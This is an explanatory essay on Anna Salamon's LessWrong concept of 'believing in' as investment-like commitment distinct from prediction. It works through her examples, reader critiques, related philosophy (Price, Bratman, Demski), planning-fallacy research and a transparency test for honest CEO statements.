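# Anna Salamon's "Believing In": commitment, prediction and hope

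## What Salamon means by "believing in"

To "believe in" a project, in Anna Salamon's sense, is to commit to it by investing effort, money or reputation in the expectation of good returns. The project may be a novel, a friendship, a business, an ethical code or a political campaign. Salamon proposed the concept in *Believing In*, an essay she posted on 8 February 2024 to LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI risk. She contrasted it with prediction, which is a belief about what is or will be the case. A person holds a prediction with some probability, and others can judge it by its accuracy. She supported the concept with examples, argument and personal experience, and called the essay a new model that could use critique.

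Salamon has degrees in mathematics and Great Books, and left graduate school in philosophy in 2008 to work on AI risk, according to the staff page of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), the workshop organisation she co-founded and now runs. In *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025) she recalls that perhaps twenty people worked on AI risk when she joined them, and that their combined hours equalled those of about five full-time staff. She devoted 2012 to 2020 to CFAR. About 1,900 guests attended its longer programmes, where they learned reasoning techniques and tried them on problems from their own lives. *CFAR's 2025/6 Updates and Fundraiser* says the organisation then went quiet until mid-2025.

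### The view she started from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who first suggested the CFAR work to Salamon, also wrote the essays from which many LessWrong readers learned what a belief is for. In 2007 he argued that a belief should tell its holder what to expect to observe or, in his well-known phrase, "pay rent" in anticipated experience. For example, two people might argue over whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it, because one uses "sound" to mean vibrations in the air and the other uses it to mean hearing in a brain. Both expect a recorder left beside the tree to play back the same thing, so they disagree only about the word.

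Yudkowsky accepted beliefs about things people cannot see if they help predict what people will observe. For example, nobody directly observes that gravity accelerates objects at 9.8 metres per second squared. But someone who believes this can calculate that a bowling ball dropped from a building 120 metres high will fall for √(2 × 120 / 9.8) seconds, or about five, and can use a clock to predict when it will land. By contrast, a student might learn for an exam that the invented novelist Wulky Wilkinsen is a "post-utopian", yet expect nothing different from the novels. Yudkowsky advised giving up beliefs of that kind.

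Salamon brought this standard to an early CFAR test session. The staff asked each volunteer to write down something they believed, and she planned to have the group work out what they would see if each belief were true and what they would see if it were false. The volunteers wrote "the environment", "kindness" and "respecting people". The exercise doesn't work for answers like these, because "kindness" isn't a claim that can be true or false. At the time she concluded that people's rationality was generally very low, and that they offered group affiliations because they did not know beliefs were supposed to be predictions.

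She now thinks the volunteers were reporting something sensible. In her revised view, people use the word "belief" for two useful activities, which one person can do at the same time. Each has its own rules for doing it well, and neither is a failed attempt at the other.

The session is weak evidence for all that. Salamon does not say how many volunteers there were or how many answered this way. One commenter on the essay found the instruction underspecified, because people who say "I believe X" instead of just "X" are either signalling some doubt or marking X as personal to them, and a moral value is an obvious thing to mark as personal. Another, whose native language has the same pair of expressions, could not imagine listing something of value when asked for examples of beliefs. The anecdote does show that some English speakers count values as beliefs, but the claim that they were talking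 about investments is Salamon's interpretation.

### Bets and kickstarters

Salamon compares beliefs to bets on outcomes the belief doesn't affect, and "believing in"s to kickstarters for outcomes the believing-in does affect. Betting on snow tomorrow doesn't change the weather, so the bettor only has to get the odds right, and wanting snow is no reason to raise them.

On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, an organiser sets a funding goal and a deadline, and backers pledge money. The site collects the money, and the project goes ahead, only if the pledges reach the goal in time. Suppose a baker asks for $20,000 and has $19,950 in pledges on the last evening. One more pledge of $50 would fund the bakery, so a backer who asks only how likely it is to open ignores the effect their own pledge could have. Salamon imagines the same kind of threshold at a party. Once enough people are visibly up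 for dancing, someone turns on the music and the rest join in.

A commenter explained the point using causal inference. The probability of X given that one observes Y, written P(X | Y), can differ greatly from the probability of X given that someone makes Y happen, written P(X | do(Y)). For example, parties where nobody is dancing by eleven mostly stay that way. But that pattern comes from rooms full of people who are waiting, so four friends can learn little from it about what would happen if they started dancing together.

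The comparison is loose in places. Kickstarter backers keep their money if a campaign fails, but a novelist who abandons a book never gets back the years spent on it. A bet can also become something like a pledge because, as another commenter observed, a trader who buys shares that pay out if an event occurs then has a reason to help it occur. So the distinction has to be between commitments that influence the outcome and those that don't, whatever the financial instrument.

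Salamon acknowledged in a later comment that these ideas were not entirely new to LessWrong. Longtime readers knew that some beliefs fulfil or undermine themselves, and that the usual mathematics of belief was not defined for such cases. She had thought this was an uninteresting edge case, but now claims that it covers much of ordinary intelligent life, because people organise complicated action this way, both alone and in groups.

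### The definition at work

Salamon gives her definition in two forms. In the first, someone who believes in X expects that it "will yield good returns if resources are invested in it". In the second, which suits certain contexts better, the speaker is already putting some or nearly all of their own resources behind X. These can come apart. An investor may expect a friend's bakery to reward whoever funds it and still keep their own money in the bank. A daughter may keep the family shop open from loyalty, expecting nothing back. Salamon lets context decide and admits that this leaves leeway. (One reviewer went further and suspected that the whole concept reduces to an ordinary prediction plus a public declaration.)

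In both forms, X is a project. A project either gives a good return on what people invest in it or doesn't, but it isn't exactly true or false. A return counts as good if it serves the investor's own goals, or if it serves other people who notice and give the investor something back, perhaps only appreciation. Any forecast involved is about the returns on investing, which need not depend on X working out as first imagined. For example, a blog post may be worth starting even if the author can see that the finished text will look nothing like the plan.

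She then translates a series of ordinary sentences, and the translations vary more than her single definition would suggest. She gives four possible readings of "I believe in being honest": the speaker may be putting resources into acting honestly, running nearly their whole life on the premise of honesty, refusing to join any project that is not itself premised on honesty, or advising the listener that honesty will be worthwhile. The third reading is closer to a rule for choosing projects, and the fourth is a prediction about someone else's investment.

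The bakery example combines both forms of the definition. A person who runs the bakery with some teammates and says "I believe in this bakery" is investing in it and also predicting that marginal investments, their own and other people's, will have good returns. That prediction is about the effect of the next hour or the next thousand dollars, so someone can make it while thinking the business may well close.

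Salamon explains "I believe in you" at the greatest length. The speaker predicts that the world will be better for your presence in it and that good will come of letting you try yourself against the world. The speaker also offers to help where helping is easy, wishes that others would do the same, and stakes some reputation on those others later being glad they helped. "I believe in this party's potential as a dance party", by contrast, makes no prediction and means only that the speaker is invested in helping to create a good one.

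Salamon's last examples are "I believe in atoms" and "I believe in God". She takes these to mean being invested in acting and reasoning on the premise that atoms are real and worth talking about, or that God is real. She is least sure of this example, and a commenter said it didn't look like the others. The doubt is justified, because atoms exist or don't exist whether or not anyone backs them. By the bets-and-kickstarters test, "atoms are real" is therefore a bet, although people can invest in a way of doing chemistry.

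Salamon added a clarification in the comments that helps with half of the problem. She described a "believing in" as, roughly, a set of belief-like premises that a person takes as given in some portion of their effort, and that usually differ from what the person believes at base. We can call such an assumption a working premise. The description fits someone who keeps up a religious practice while unsure that God exists, but it fits the chemist badly, because the chemist predicts that atoms are there.

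### Does English work this way?

Salamon claims that people who naturally say "believing in" almost always mean what she means by it. She does not claim the reverse, because people can express the same thing without the word "in". For example, "I believe it takes a village to raise a child" often declares support for a political project. Her claim about usage matters to her because she could have called her concept "targets" or "aims" instead. When a reviewer of the essay worried that the idea might spread further than its usefulness warranted, she replied that, for her, whether she was right to borrow such a common phrase depended on whether the model basically predicts its ordinary meaning.

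Grammar partly supports Salamon's distinction. One commenter pointed out that "believe that" usually needs a whole sentence after it, which can be true or false, while "believe in" takes a noun. The commenter could accept that a person believes in Thor and still doubt that the person believes that Thor casts a shadow in sunlight. But speakers freely use each phrase in the other's sense. In *little echo*, a LessWrong thread from December 2025, a participant who agrees with Salamon quotes "I believe that we will win", from an advertisement for the United States men's team at the 2014 World Cup. The team did not win, but few supporters can have meant the slogan as a forecast.

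The commenter who could not imagine listing values also disagreed with Salamon about "I believe in you". To this reader, it means that a bet on your success would be a good one, without offering help or suggesting that anyone should invest. Another commenter cited a dictionary sense, "trust, faith, or confidence in someone or something", and thought the matter obvious. They have a point, since one of Salamon's own examples, "I believe in your ability to win this race", sounds much like a favourable forecast. If they are right, Salamon's "almost always" is too strong. Forecasting and investing are still different, though, and the first commenter's objection is to the label, since they granted that something similar happens in the mind but saw no connection to the notion of believing.

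Another commenter raised a harder problem, using an example Salamon had linked from the animated series *Avatar*, in which Katara declares her belief in the young hero Aang. The commenter wrote that Katara is plainly making a prediction and also inviting the audience to support Aang. She invites them because Aang can save the world, and their support makes him more likely to succeed. Perhaps, then, the prediction and the support reinforce each other. Such a loop is consistent with Salamon's claim that prediction and believing in are distinct but compatible, but it means that nobody can settle how much to invest in Aang without first estimating his chances.

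Readers discussed whether "I value" could replace "I believe in". One answered that "I believe in this team" expresses a wish to invest hard on the assumption that the team can deliver, while "I value this team" means only that the team is good as it stands. Another thought that the substitution fails for "I believe in you" but works almost perfectly for "the environment". This is awkward for Salamon, because "the environment" was one of the answers that prompted her thinking. "I value" fits the answers from the test session about as well as her model does, so the evidence for her model has to come from the examples of teams, bakeries and parties.

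One commenter had long translated "I believe in" as "I support" and wanted to drop the phrase altogether. The commenter traced the confusion to religious faith, because the Apostles' Creed opens with *Credo in Deum*, "I believe in God", which combines the claim that God exists with allegiance to God. The commenter suggested that people who insist on religious language should use openly religious wording and say that around here we worship being on time. According to another reader, "believe" descends from a Germanic verb meaning to hold dear, and the sense of accepting something as true appeared only in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries. If so, the use that puzzled Salamon at the test session is the older one. This too is an argument about words, since neither history settles what a speaker means today and "support" would serve for much of what she describes.

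A commenter likened the essay to Ludwig Wittgenstein's language games, the idea that one should look at the role a phrase plays instead of its literal content. Salamon, who said she had not read Wittgenstein, agreed that there was something in common but made a narrower claim. She replied that someone who says they "believe in" something endorses a particular project that can take investment, commits to investing in it, and predicts a return. Someone who says "Wulky Wilkinsen is a post-utopian" does none of these things.

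Another participant thought J. L. Austin was the closer match. Austin, a philosopher of language, used "illocutionary act" for something a person does by saying something, such as promising. The speaker must make clear to someone else that the act is taking place, and the act has conventional consequences such as rights, commitments or obligations. The participant wrote that Salamon had explained those consequences well for one phrase, but that some of her contrasts with beliefs would apply equally to illocutionary acts in general. This makes her concept less novel, since a promise isn't a prediction either. The concepts still differ, because Austin's acts need an audience, while a novelist can believe in an unfinished book, in Salamon's sense, and work on it without telling anyone.

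The idea of rent also gives Salamon an answer to readers who suspect that people mostly say "I believe in" to associate themselves with something admirable, which was her own first reading of the test session. She accepts that a fair amount of nonsense is called belief, but replies that sorting it out requires knowing what the sound version looks like. On her account, people who believe in something in the sound sense spend time or money on it, or risk their reputation for it. She does not report asking the volunteers whether they had recently done any of this for kindness or the environment.

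## How a commitment is weighed and how it gathers support

Anyone with limited time and money has to choose which projects to put them into. In *Believing In*, Salamon lists four differences between choosing well and predicting well, and four similarities. She picked the items "kinda at random" and says the lists are far from complete.

### What makes a commitment worth making

Wanting a library to stay open is a reason to campaign for it, though not a reason to forecast that it will. Salamon therefore says that people should prefer to believe in good things, all else equal. She gives no formula for how much the goodness should count. The following rule is not hers, but it fits her account. Invest when:

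(chance of success with your effort − chance without it) × value of success > cost of your effort

Suppose an organiser thinks the town library has a 10% chance of surviving if she does nothing and a 35% chance if she campaigns. Its survival is worth $8,000 to her, and she values the evenings the campaign would take at $1,500. Campaigning adds 25 percentage points, which is worth 0.25 × $8,000 = $2,000, so she should campaign even though the library will probably close anyway. If the library were already 95% safe and her campaign made it 96% safe, the benefit would be only $80, far less than the value of her evenings.

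Both chances in the rule are about what would happen if she acted or didn't act. A commenter on the essay distinguished this causal kind of probability from the observed kind. She can't find these chances by looking up how often libraries with campaigns survive, because people may mostly campaign for libraries that already have supporters on the council. The rule also treats failure as worth nothing, whereas Salamon would count what a person learns from a failed attempt as part of the return. For example, a first attempt at a friendship often shows a person what to try next.

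The strength of a belief in something is also expressed differently from the strength of a prediction. People say "I believe very strongly in honesty", whereas a forecaster would say that a policy of honesty has about a 70% chance of good results on average. Salamon's example is Bob, who is investing deeply in a new bakery and will probably keep going through considerable hardship, though he won't be too surprised if it fails. She thinks other people often care more about Bob's commitment than his chance of success. This seems right for an employee who wonders whether Bob will turn up in February, but a bank deciding whether to lend to him would want to know both.

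Publicity can improve a project's chances, though it usually doesn't affect whether a forecast about outside events comes true. A village benefits from knowing what its members have committed to, and people who want to dance need to know who else would join them. In the rule above, publicity raises the chance of success with your effort. Salamon says only that commitments should "often" be public, and a novelist may gain little by announcing a book.

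Salamon also recommends projects that fit easily in people's minds. Being inspiring can help a project, though it doesn't improve a forecast. She cites the tidying consultant Marie Kondo, who claims that people find it easier to tidy a house when they have a single vision of it that they care about. Salamon has found the same at home and thinks it holds for organisations too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI alignment, seemed to her to work much better after it spun out CFAR and a conference series called the Singularity Summits, leaving only the research. This is one insider's impression of one organisation, and other things may have changed at the same time.

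Predictions and commitments are alike in that people use both as premises for action, so someone who knows what Bob predicts and what he believes in can guess much of what he will do. If he chooses either foolishly, his actions will do him no good.

Predictions and commitments also both have to be logically consistent. Salamon imagines a bakery whose owner counts on at least 200 visitors a day, and says that the owner's picture of the queue, the arrival times and the serving time has to be consistent with that number. Suppose half the visitors come between seven and nine in the morning and each takes three minutes to serve. Those hundred people need 300 minutes of serving, but one person at the counter has only 120, so the owner needs three people there or a different plan. For predictions, probability improves on this kind of plain logic, and Salamon doesn't know whether commitments have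 an equivalent.

People can learn from experience in both cases. For example, Salamon says many people once believed in Marxism and stopped partly because of Stalin. But a failed project is harder to learn from than a failed forecast. If the organiser's numbers are right, her campaign had a 65% chance of failing, so she can learn little from one closed library about whether she chose badly.

Salamon suspects that rules like these would hold for at least some alien species, and tentatively guesses that they would hold even for minds far more powerful than ours. She says they might instead be like the advice to stay three seconds behind the car in front, which suits human limitations. Her examples all come from people, so we can't tell from them which is right.

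### Pledges, critical mass and reputation

The last similarity is that a group can combine many people's commitments, much as a prediction market combines forecasts into a price. Salamon sketches how in a footnote. People publicly commit some of their resources to a project, and when it has enough support, the group carries it out. Backers gain reputation from observers who like the result, and lose it if the result is bad or the effort produces nothing. The more reputation backers have, the more their next pledges count. Salamon thinks something similar may happen among the competing parts of one person's mind.

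Here is Salamon's dance party example with invented numbers. Twenty guests are standing around, and the music will start once their pledges to dance reach a total weight of 6. An ordinary guest's pledge has a weight of 1, but Fred's has a weight of 3 because people enjoyed the last party he livened up. Fred says he wants to dance and two friends join him, which brings the total to 5. Another guest brings it to 6, and somebody turns on the music. Without Fred, it would have taken six people instead of four.

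The evening goes well, and each of the four gains half a point. At the next party Fred has 3.5 points and the others have 1.5 each, so Fred and any two of them can reach 6.5 by themselves. Fred proposes that everyone leave for a club across town. Two of his friends back him and the whole party follows, but the club is closed on Mondays. The guests take a point from each of the three, who now have a total of 3.5 and can't move the next party by themselves.

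So the group does correct itself, but only after wasting an evening. Salamon's steps also give people no way to pledge against a project, so a guest who knew the club's opening hours could only have withheld one point of support, which would have made no difference. And Fred earned his reputation by getting people to dance, which is no evidence that he knows when clubs are open.

Under this model, backing worthwhile long shots also loses people reputation on average unless the unlikely successes earn large rewards. If the library organiser loses one point of reputation when her campaign fails, she has to gain about 1.9 points when it succeeds to break even on average (0.65 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 1.86). Salamon's example of a large reward is Martin Luther King, who backed civil rights when the cause was "trading at a low price", had a huge effect, and gained massive reputation because many people were glad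 afterwards. However, much of that appreciation came after his death, when it could no longer add weight to his pledges.

Salamon calls this a toy model and concedes that some readers may find it "made of unprincipled duct tape" and prefer policy markets, in which traders bet on what would happen under each possible course of action. She replies that nobody could run such a market over every novel a person might write. Someone who believes in a particular novel stakes their reputation on the claim that it deserves other people's attention, which leaves a group with few enough options to consider. Readers asked what mathematics would combine such pledges accurately and give people the right incentives. They suggested reputation systems and quadratic funding, a way of matching donations that favours projects with many donors, but nobody worked out an answer.

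### Waiting to see and making it happen

Salamon thinks some people miss out on good things because they treat their own lives as something to forecast. She quotes Yudkowsky's advice to let the evidence blow you about "as though you are a leaf". This is a good attitude for predicting tomorrow's weather, since a forecaster who resists the evidence will be wrong more often, but a bad one for a conversation you are taking part in.

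Salamon's clearest example comes from her time at a high school maths camp, where her friend Kate said she sometimes scooted around an empty room making train noises to cheer herself up. Salamon had thought that being truthful meant passively observing her mood, so she was appalled, but she was also inspired because she sensed that Kate was doing something right.

Salamon thinks she has since seen LessWrong users wait passively to see whether a friendship, a walk or a conversation would go well, because they did not want to pretend something was true when it wasn't. She recommends choosing a pattern worth trying and acting on it. For example, a member of a group can decide that a newcomer is welcome and publicly vouch for them.

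The commenter's distinction between observing an event and causing it explains why the passive approach goes wrong. Suppose two in ten newcomers come back after an evening when nobody talks to them, and five in ten come back after someone introduces them around. A member who predicts a 20% return rate and waits is forecasting accurately, but the rate is that low partly because the member didn't introduce anyone.

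The anecdote about Kate shows that at least one person applied a forecaster's habits to her own mood. It is less clear that such habits explain the bystanders' silence. Salamon doesn't report asking them, and many people who have never heard of Bayesian reasoning stand silently at parties because they are shy.

One reader extended the argument to whole communities. When people ask what a priest's call to communal prayer is for and stop going, they may lose the company and the quiet time along with the doctrine. The same reader mentioned gri-gri, a preparation that supposedly protects people from bullets if they follow certain rituals. Its recipe came to an elder in a dream in 2012. Belief in it might help a village stand together against well-armed neighbours. But this example goes further than Salamon does, because the villagers hold a false prediction and someone who relies on it can be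 shot.

### Is it only a prediction and a declaration?

One reviewer suspected that "I believe in X" reduces to a prediction about returns plus a public declaration, but thought this would still be useful to point out. For example, if "I believe in democracy" works this way, evidence about returns could change the speaker's mind more easily than it could change a basic value.

The declaration is the weaker half of this proposal, since the novelist who works in secret makes none. The prediction isn't enough by itself either. If the library organiser expects exactly the same return from a campaign for the swimming pool, and has time for only one campaign, she still has to choose between them. Salamon makes this point in a parenthesis, calling a believing-in "a choice and not simply a prediction".

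The reviewer could answer that a prediction plus a decision is no more mysterious than a prediction plus a declaration. That seems correct, and it means Salamon has named a useful combination of familiar things. People may still need the name, since they may handle the combination badly if they mistake it for a forecast.

Philosophers had argued over a similar reduction long before. In *Belief 'In' and Belief 'That'* (1965), H. H. Price distinguished a factual sense of "believe in" from an evaluative one. Believing in fairies, in the factual sense, is just believing that they exist, while believing in your doctor, in the evaluative sense, is esteeming and trusting the doctor. To illustrate the difference, Price noted that some geographers in 1492 may have agreed with Columbus that there was a westerly sea route to the Indies, but Columbus was prepared to risk his life on it.

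Price then tried to turn the evaluative sense into a belief about facts and values. On this view, I believe in my doctor if I believe that the doctor is good at curing diseases and that this is a good thing. Both parts are necessary, because we might think someone is good at extracting information by torture and for that reason not believe in him. The belief must also be about the future, since we expect the doctor to go on being good at curing diseases, and Price saw a connection with hope here.

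Price found the analysis helpful but incomplete. We can believe in a friend who is no good at anything. Someone could also accept every proposition about a doctor's skill without trusting the doctor, because trust involves a "warmth" that agreeing to a proposition lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Habberley Price* also says that he thought believing in someone can't always be reduced to accepting propositions because trust involves feeling.

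Price and the reviewer are therefore close on the prediction but disagree about what to add to it. Price adds a feeling and Salamon adds a choice to invest, and a person can have either without the other. Price described a bedridden man who firmly believes in taking a cold bath every morning but has never been able to take one. He values the practice but has invested nothing in it, except perhaps by recommending it to others. Saying that he "believes in" cold baths is ordinary English, which counts against Salamon's claim that people who say "believing in" almost always mean what she means. Conversely, Bob could keep investing in his bakery on a morning when he feels no warmth towards it.

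Price also helps with two of Salamon's difficulties. She was unsure about "I believe in atoms", and he would say that the phrase can just mean that atoms exist. But he thought belief in a theory could involve more. He suggested that in the early days of quantum theory, many scientists relied on it as a powerful instrument while knowing that it contained unresolved paradoxes. They can't have believed it was entirely correct, so they were using it as a working premise. Price also offers a question to ask about anyone we believe in, "As what?" Fred's guests believed in him as someone who could start a dance, and they should have asked somebody else about the club.

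### Steam and active inference

Two years before Salamon's essay, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski proposed a similar quantity in *Steam* (2022), which grew out of a discussion with Sahil Kulshrestha. Steam is roughly the energy behind a plan. An idea has little steam when someone first thinks of it, and more once that person starts planning and then acting. Demski speculated that steam might be a third "cognitive currency" alongside probability and utility. It could help with a paradox about procrastination, in which someone who is certain to do a task eventually can always put it off, and so may never do it. If steam is limited, they can't count on having it later.

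Demski also thought that willpower might mostly be trust in oneself. Someone who is good at puzzles but doesn't know it will avoid them and give up early, so for most purposes they are bad at puzzles. Salamon welcomed the idea and said that her "believing in"s were perhaps her attempt to model how people allocate steam. Demski has since come to think of steam mainly as a person's probabilities for their own future actions. That would bring steam back towards prediction, though of a kind that helps to make itself true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Price had considered such cases. He argued that if a team's conviction that it can win helps it to win, the conviction is one of the causes of the result, and its truth remains an objective matter.

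Other readers turned to active inference, a theory on which the brain both predicts what it will sense and acts to make its predictions come true. One of them said that expecting something and steering towards it are then the same process, so unsurprisingly we use similar words for them. A second reader preferred to separate what the person wants and what they expect into two probability distributions, with action reducing the gap between them. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distributions match. Suppose a host's preferred distribution gives a newcomer a 90% chance of returning, but the host expects a 30% chance. The divergence of the expectation from the preference is about 1.03. If an introduction raises the expected chance to 70%, the divergence falls to about 0.15.

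The version with two distributions fits Salamon's account better, because people can try for things they don't expect. In another LessWrong discussion, a participant recalled running for a train that he was sure he was too late to catch. He caught it because the train was a few minutes late.

### Starting, stopping and being wrong

When LessWrong's moderators featured the essay, they asked how one comes to believe in something, how one stops, and how one can do so wrongly. Salamon's account partly answers these questions. The investment rule covers starting, and also stopping if one counts only future costs. Suppose the library organiser has already spent $1,000 worth of evenings and has $500 worth to go. The council then brings its vote forward, so that finishing the campaign would raise the library's chances by only five percentage points. That increase is worth $400 to her, less than the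 $500 worth of evenings still needed, so she should stop.

But Bob's staff rely on him because he won't redo this calculation every time business is slow. A commitment is less useful to other people if its holder reconsiders it every day. Salamon doesn't say how much bad news should end one.

Salamon's footnote suggests how a commitment can be mistaken, because a backer stakes their reputation on two things: that enough people will join, and that the project will be good if they do. A backer mostly wastes their own effort if too few people join, but everyone suffers from the mistake if enough people join a bad project, as with Fred's trip to the club.

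## Keeping forecasts accurate and statements honest

People who commit to a long shot have to act for months as though it will work. They may come to expect that it will, or lead others to expect it. Salamon thinks they can avoid both, and in *Believing In* she starts with a small example, writing a difficult email.

### The three-hour email

To write the email, Salamon has to find the right words, work out her main idea, and decide whether each paragraph is good enough. All these choices trade quality against time, and she makes most of them without stopping to think. If she works from the premise that the email will take "about three hours", she can make these tradeoffs consistently. Otherwise she may spend several minutes on an arbitrary sentence and then hurry through the ones that matter.

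Salamon's email takes three hours if the printer works, nobody phones with anything urgent, and she notices no major new confusion in her own thinking. Many things can make the writing slower and almost nothing can make it faster, so her forecast should be longer than three hours. She uses ten hours as an illustration.

To see where ten hours might come from, suppose half of such emails take 3 hours, a quarter take 10 because she finds a gap in the argument, and a quarter take 24 because she has to rethink the whole argument. The average is 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 24 = 10 hours. If the email has twelve paragraphs, the three-hour premise allows 15 minutes for each. Spreading the ten hours evenly would allow 50 minutes for each, and she would be polishing paragraphs with time she needs only if the argument has a gap or has to be rethought.

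So if the email takes eight hours, she hasn't made a forecasting error, because she never forecast three. She may still have chosen a bad premise. If aiming for three hours made her so hasty that she had to send a correction the next day, five would have been better. By the fourth hour she needs a new premise anyway. Salamon expects such changes, and says that what a person believes in should be "a useful stepping-stone" to the next attempt.

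The philosopher Michael Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, had already argued that people reason both from their beliefs and from things they accept in one context, under practical pressure, but would not accept in another. For example, a couple who expect 80 of their 100 invited guests may accept that all 100 are coming when they order chairs, because running out would be worse than having some left over. They wouldn't accept it when betting with a friend on the attendance. Bratman distinguished this kind of acceptance from mere supposition or pretence, and the couple act on it by paying for 100 chairs.

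Bratman explains in the opening of his essay, reprinted in 1999, that people need plans because they have limited resources and must coordinate with each other and with themselves. That is close to Salamon's reason for the three-hour premise. But he also requires plans to be consistent with the planner's beliefs. "Finish in three hours" is hard to reconcile with a forecast of ten hours, but "write at the pace of a three-hour run" is compatible with it. His emphasis on context also suggests a rule for honesty. Three hours is a premise for choosing words, so when a colleague asks when the email will arrive, Salamon should answer from her forecast.

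### Do optimistic times speed up the work?

Salamon admits that she is "cheating" with this example, because she had already read the research on the planning fallacy, people's tendency to be confident that their own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses. The 33 who finished while the researchers were keeping records had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could, and fewer than half finished by that date.

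Salamon thinks people give overly optimistic completion times because they are sensibly "believing in" them, and that most have no clear way to tell this apart from predicting. Buehler and colleagues tested a related possibility, that students were only naming dates they hoped for. In a second study, they asked 104 students about tasks for the coming week and told some of them that the purpose was to see how accurate their predictions were. Those students were just as optimistic as the rest, so they seem to have meant the dates as forecasts. On average, the students were 74% sure of finishing their academic projects by the date they gave, but they finished only 37% of them by then. If they were also using the dates as targets, doing so had made their forecasts inaccurate.

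In a third study, students thought aloud while predicting. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for the task and 3% were about possible obstacles. They were imagining the task going smoothly and basing their predictions on that.

If optimism makes people work faster, correcting it could slow them down. In the fourth study, which bears on this, researchers gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour, with a deadline of one or two weeks, and the computer recorded when they finished. Before predicting when they would finish, some students recalled how they had done on similar assignments. Others did this and also wrote a story in which the new assignment went the same way.

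| Before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special task | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% |
| Recalled them and wrote the story | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% |

The differences in actual finishing times were not statistically significant. Students whose predictions were about a day and a half later did not detectably slow down, which is encouraging for anyone who wants both realistic forecasts and hard work. Their individual predictions were no more accurate, missing by about 1.9 days on average against 1.8 in the first group, but they missed in both directions. Deadlines did change behaviour. Students with one week finished after 4.3 days on average, and those with two weeks after 9.1. A deadline is more like a target than a forecast is, but these students would have lost course credit for missing theirs, whereas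 Salamon faces no penalty for a slow email.

Buehler, Peetz and Griffin (2010), in *Finishing on time*, tested the effect of predictions directly. In four experiments they used anchoring, in which a starting value pulls people's estimates towards it, to get participants to predict relatively early or late completion. The predictions influenced when people finished tasks done in a single session, but not tasks that needed several. They concluded that a prediction helps people to get started and that its influence fades over a long project. This suggests that a prediction could help Salamon finish the email if she writes it in one sitting, but would help less with a novel or a bakery. The 1994 tutorial showed no such effect, even though it was short enough for one sitting. Perhaps the shift in predictions there was too small, or there were too few students, to detect one.

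Both teams changed people's forecasts and then looked at when those people started or finished. Salamon claims that holding a three-hour premise and a ten-hour forecast together helps someone divide the time better between sentences. Testing that would take a different experiment. There may also be a drawback she leaves out, since people who miss a deadline can lose the motivation to finish, especially if they aren't busy.

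### Trying hard at poor odds

Salamon had to learn not to mind missing what she then called her "target". She spent about 20 hours practising difficult games, where the target was to win, and tried to keep playing for it while knowing that she probably wouldn't succeed. Eventually she could try fully for a target whatever she thought her chances were. In chess, for example, a player who has lost a rook may have a 10% chance of winning. Their best approach is still to look for the moves that could win, and they will miss those moves if they put in only 10% of the effort.

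She thinks it was hard at first because each failure hurt her ego and she flinched from the shame. That reaction makes sense if "I'm going to win" is a prediction, because losing then proves her wrong. It makes less sense if she is only betting that it will be useful to work as if she is going to win, because that bet can be right even if she loses.

This is one person's recollection. Salamon doesn't say which games she played or whether she wrote down her odds, so we can't check that her forecasts stayed accurate while her effort rose. Adam Scholl and Ben Weinstein-Raun described learning something similar, though each thought about it differently. Salamon asked readers for more experiences, particularly from teams.

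In *Irrationality is Socially Strategic*, another LessWrong writer, Valentine (2026), doubts that accuracy always helps us. He argues that truth-seeking works well on problems we can view from outside, as an entomologist views an ant colony, but is often a terrible approach when our own beliefs are part of the problem. His example is a man approaching a woman he is interested in. If she responds better to him when he assumes she probably likes him, an accurate estimate puts him at a disadvantage.

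A commenter replied that confidence doesn't have to depend on the odds. The commenter had written down how likely each message they sent on a dating site was to get a reply, and didn't think this had made them less confident, even though most messages got none. If a man knows that an approach has a 5% chance of success, he learns almost nothing about himself from a rejection. Even if he makes twenty independent approaches, the chance that they all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. But a man with no idea of his chances can take every rejection as evidence that he is a failure, and will be anxious about being rejected again. This is very close to Salamon's explanation of her own shame, and it suggests that an honest forecast can make trying easier.

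Another commenter said that the most successful men they had seen didn't assume a woman would like them, but weren't worried that she wouldn't. Valentine strongly agreed that the man could change how he relates to the situation so that truth-seeking stops hurting him. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the trouble comes from the situation or from the man's own worrying, and both sides rely on anecdotes.

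### What a CEO may say

When a project needs backers, other people's forecasts matter too. Salamon imagines the CEO of a small business who is looking for investors, or who wants staff to work hard in return for a share of its future. The CEO gains if these people are too optimistic, while they lose on average. Salamon adds that deceiving them also gives other people less reason to trust each other, and may harm a CEO who finds self-deception the easiest way to do it. But the CEO also has the honest job of working out how the business could succeed, clearly enough for the staff to join in.

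To tell these apart, Salamon asks whether the CEO's statements would still have their intended effect if listeners could see the process that produced them. We can call this the transparency test and apply it to three sentences from a CEO who privately gives the business a 30% chance of making a profit next year.

A CEO tells an investor, "We have a 90% chance of making a profit next year." A $10,000 investment will return $25,000 if the company makes a profit and nothing if it doesn't. The expected return is $22,500 if the chance of profit is 90%, but only $7,500 if it is 30%. An investor who could see that the CEO had picked 90% to make the offer attractive would not invest.

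The CEO could say, "We're planning everything around 200 customers a day. I think we have a 30% chance, and I'm putting my own savings in." This is honest if the savings are real. Listeners know how the CEO arrived at the plan, and those who join do so on those terms. The investor above should decline, but an employee who would learn a lot from the attempt might sensibly accept.

Whether the CEO's statement "We will win" is honest depends on what the CEO is trying to do. If the staff know the odds and the CEO wants to cheer them up, the statement will still work if they see why the CEO said it. If the CEO hopes an investor in the audience will take it as a forecast, it won't work if the investor sees that intention. The same statement in one speech can therefore be honest towards some listeners and deceptive towards others.

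The test also rules out true statements that mislead. "Our sales doubled last month" may be accurate for a bakery that went from selling two wedding cakes to four, but it stops impressing people once they see why the CEO chose that figure. A CEO can also decline to give odds. Valentine recommends openly saying that you are keeping something private instead of lying about it, which is fine here unless the CEO stays silent so that people will keep believing a false estimate.

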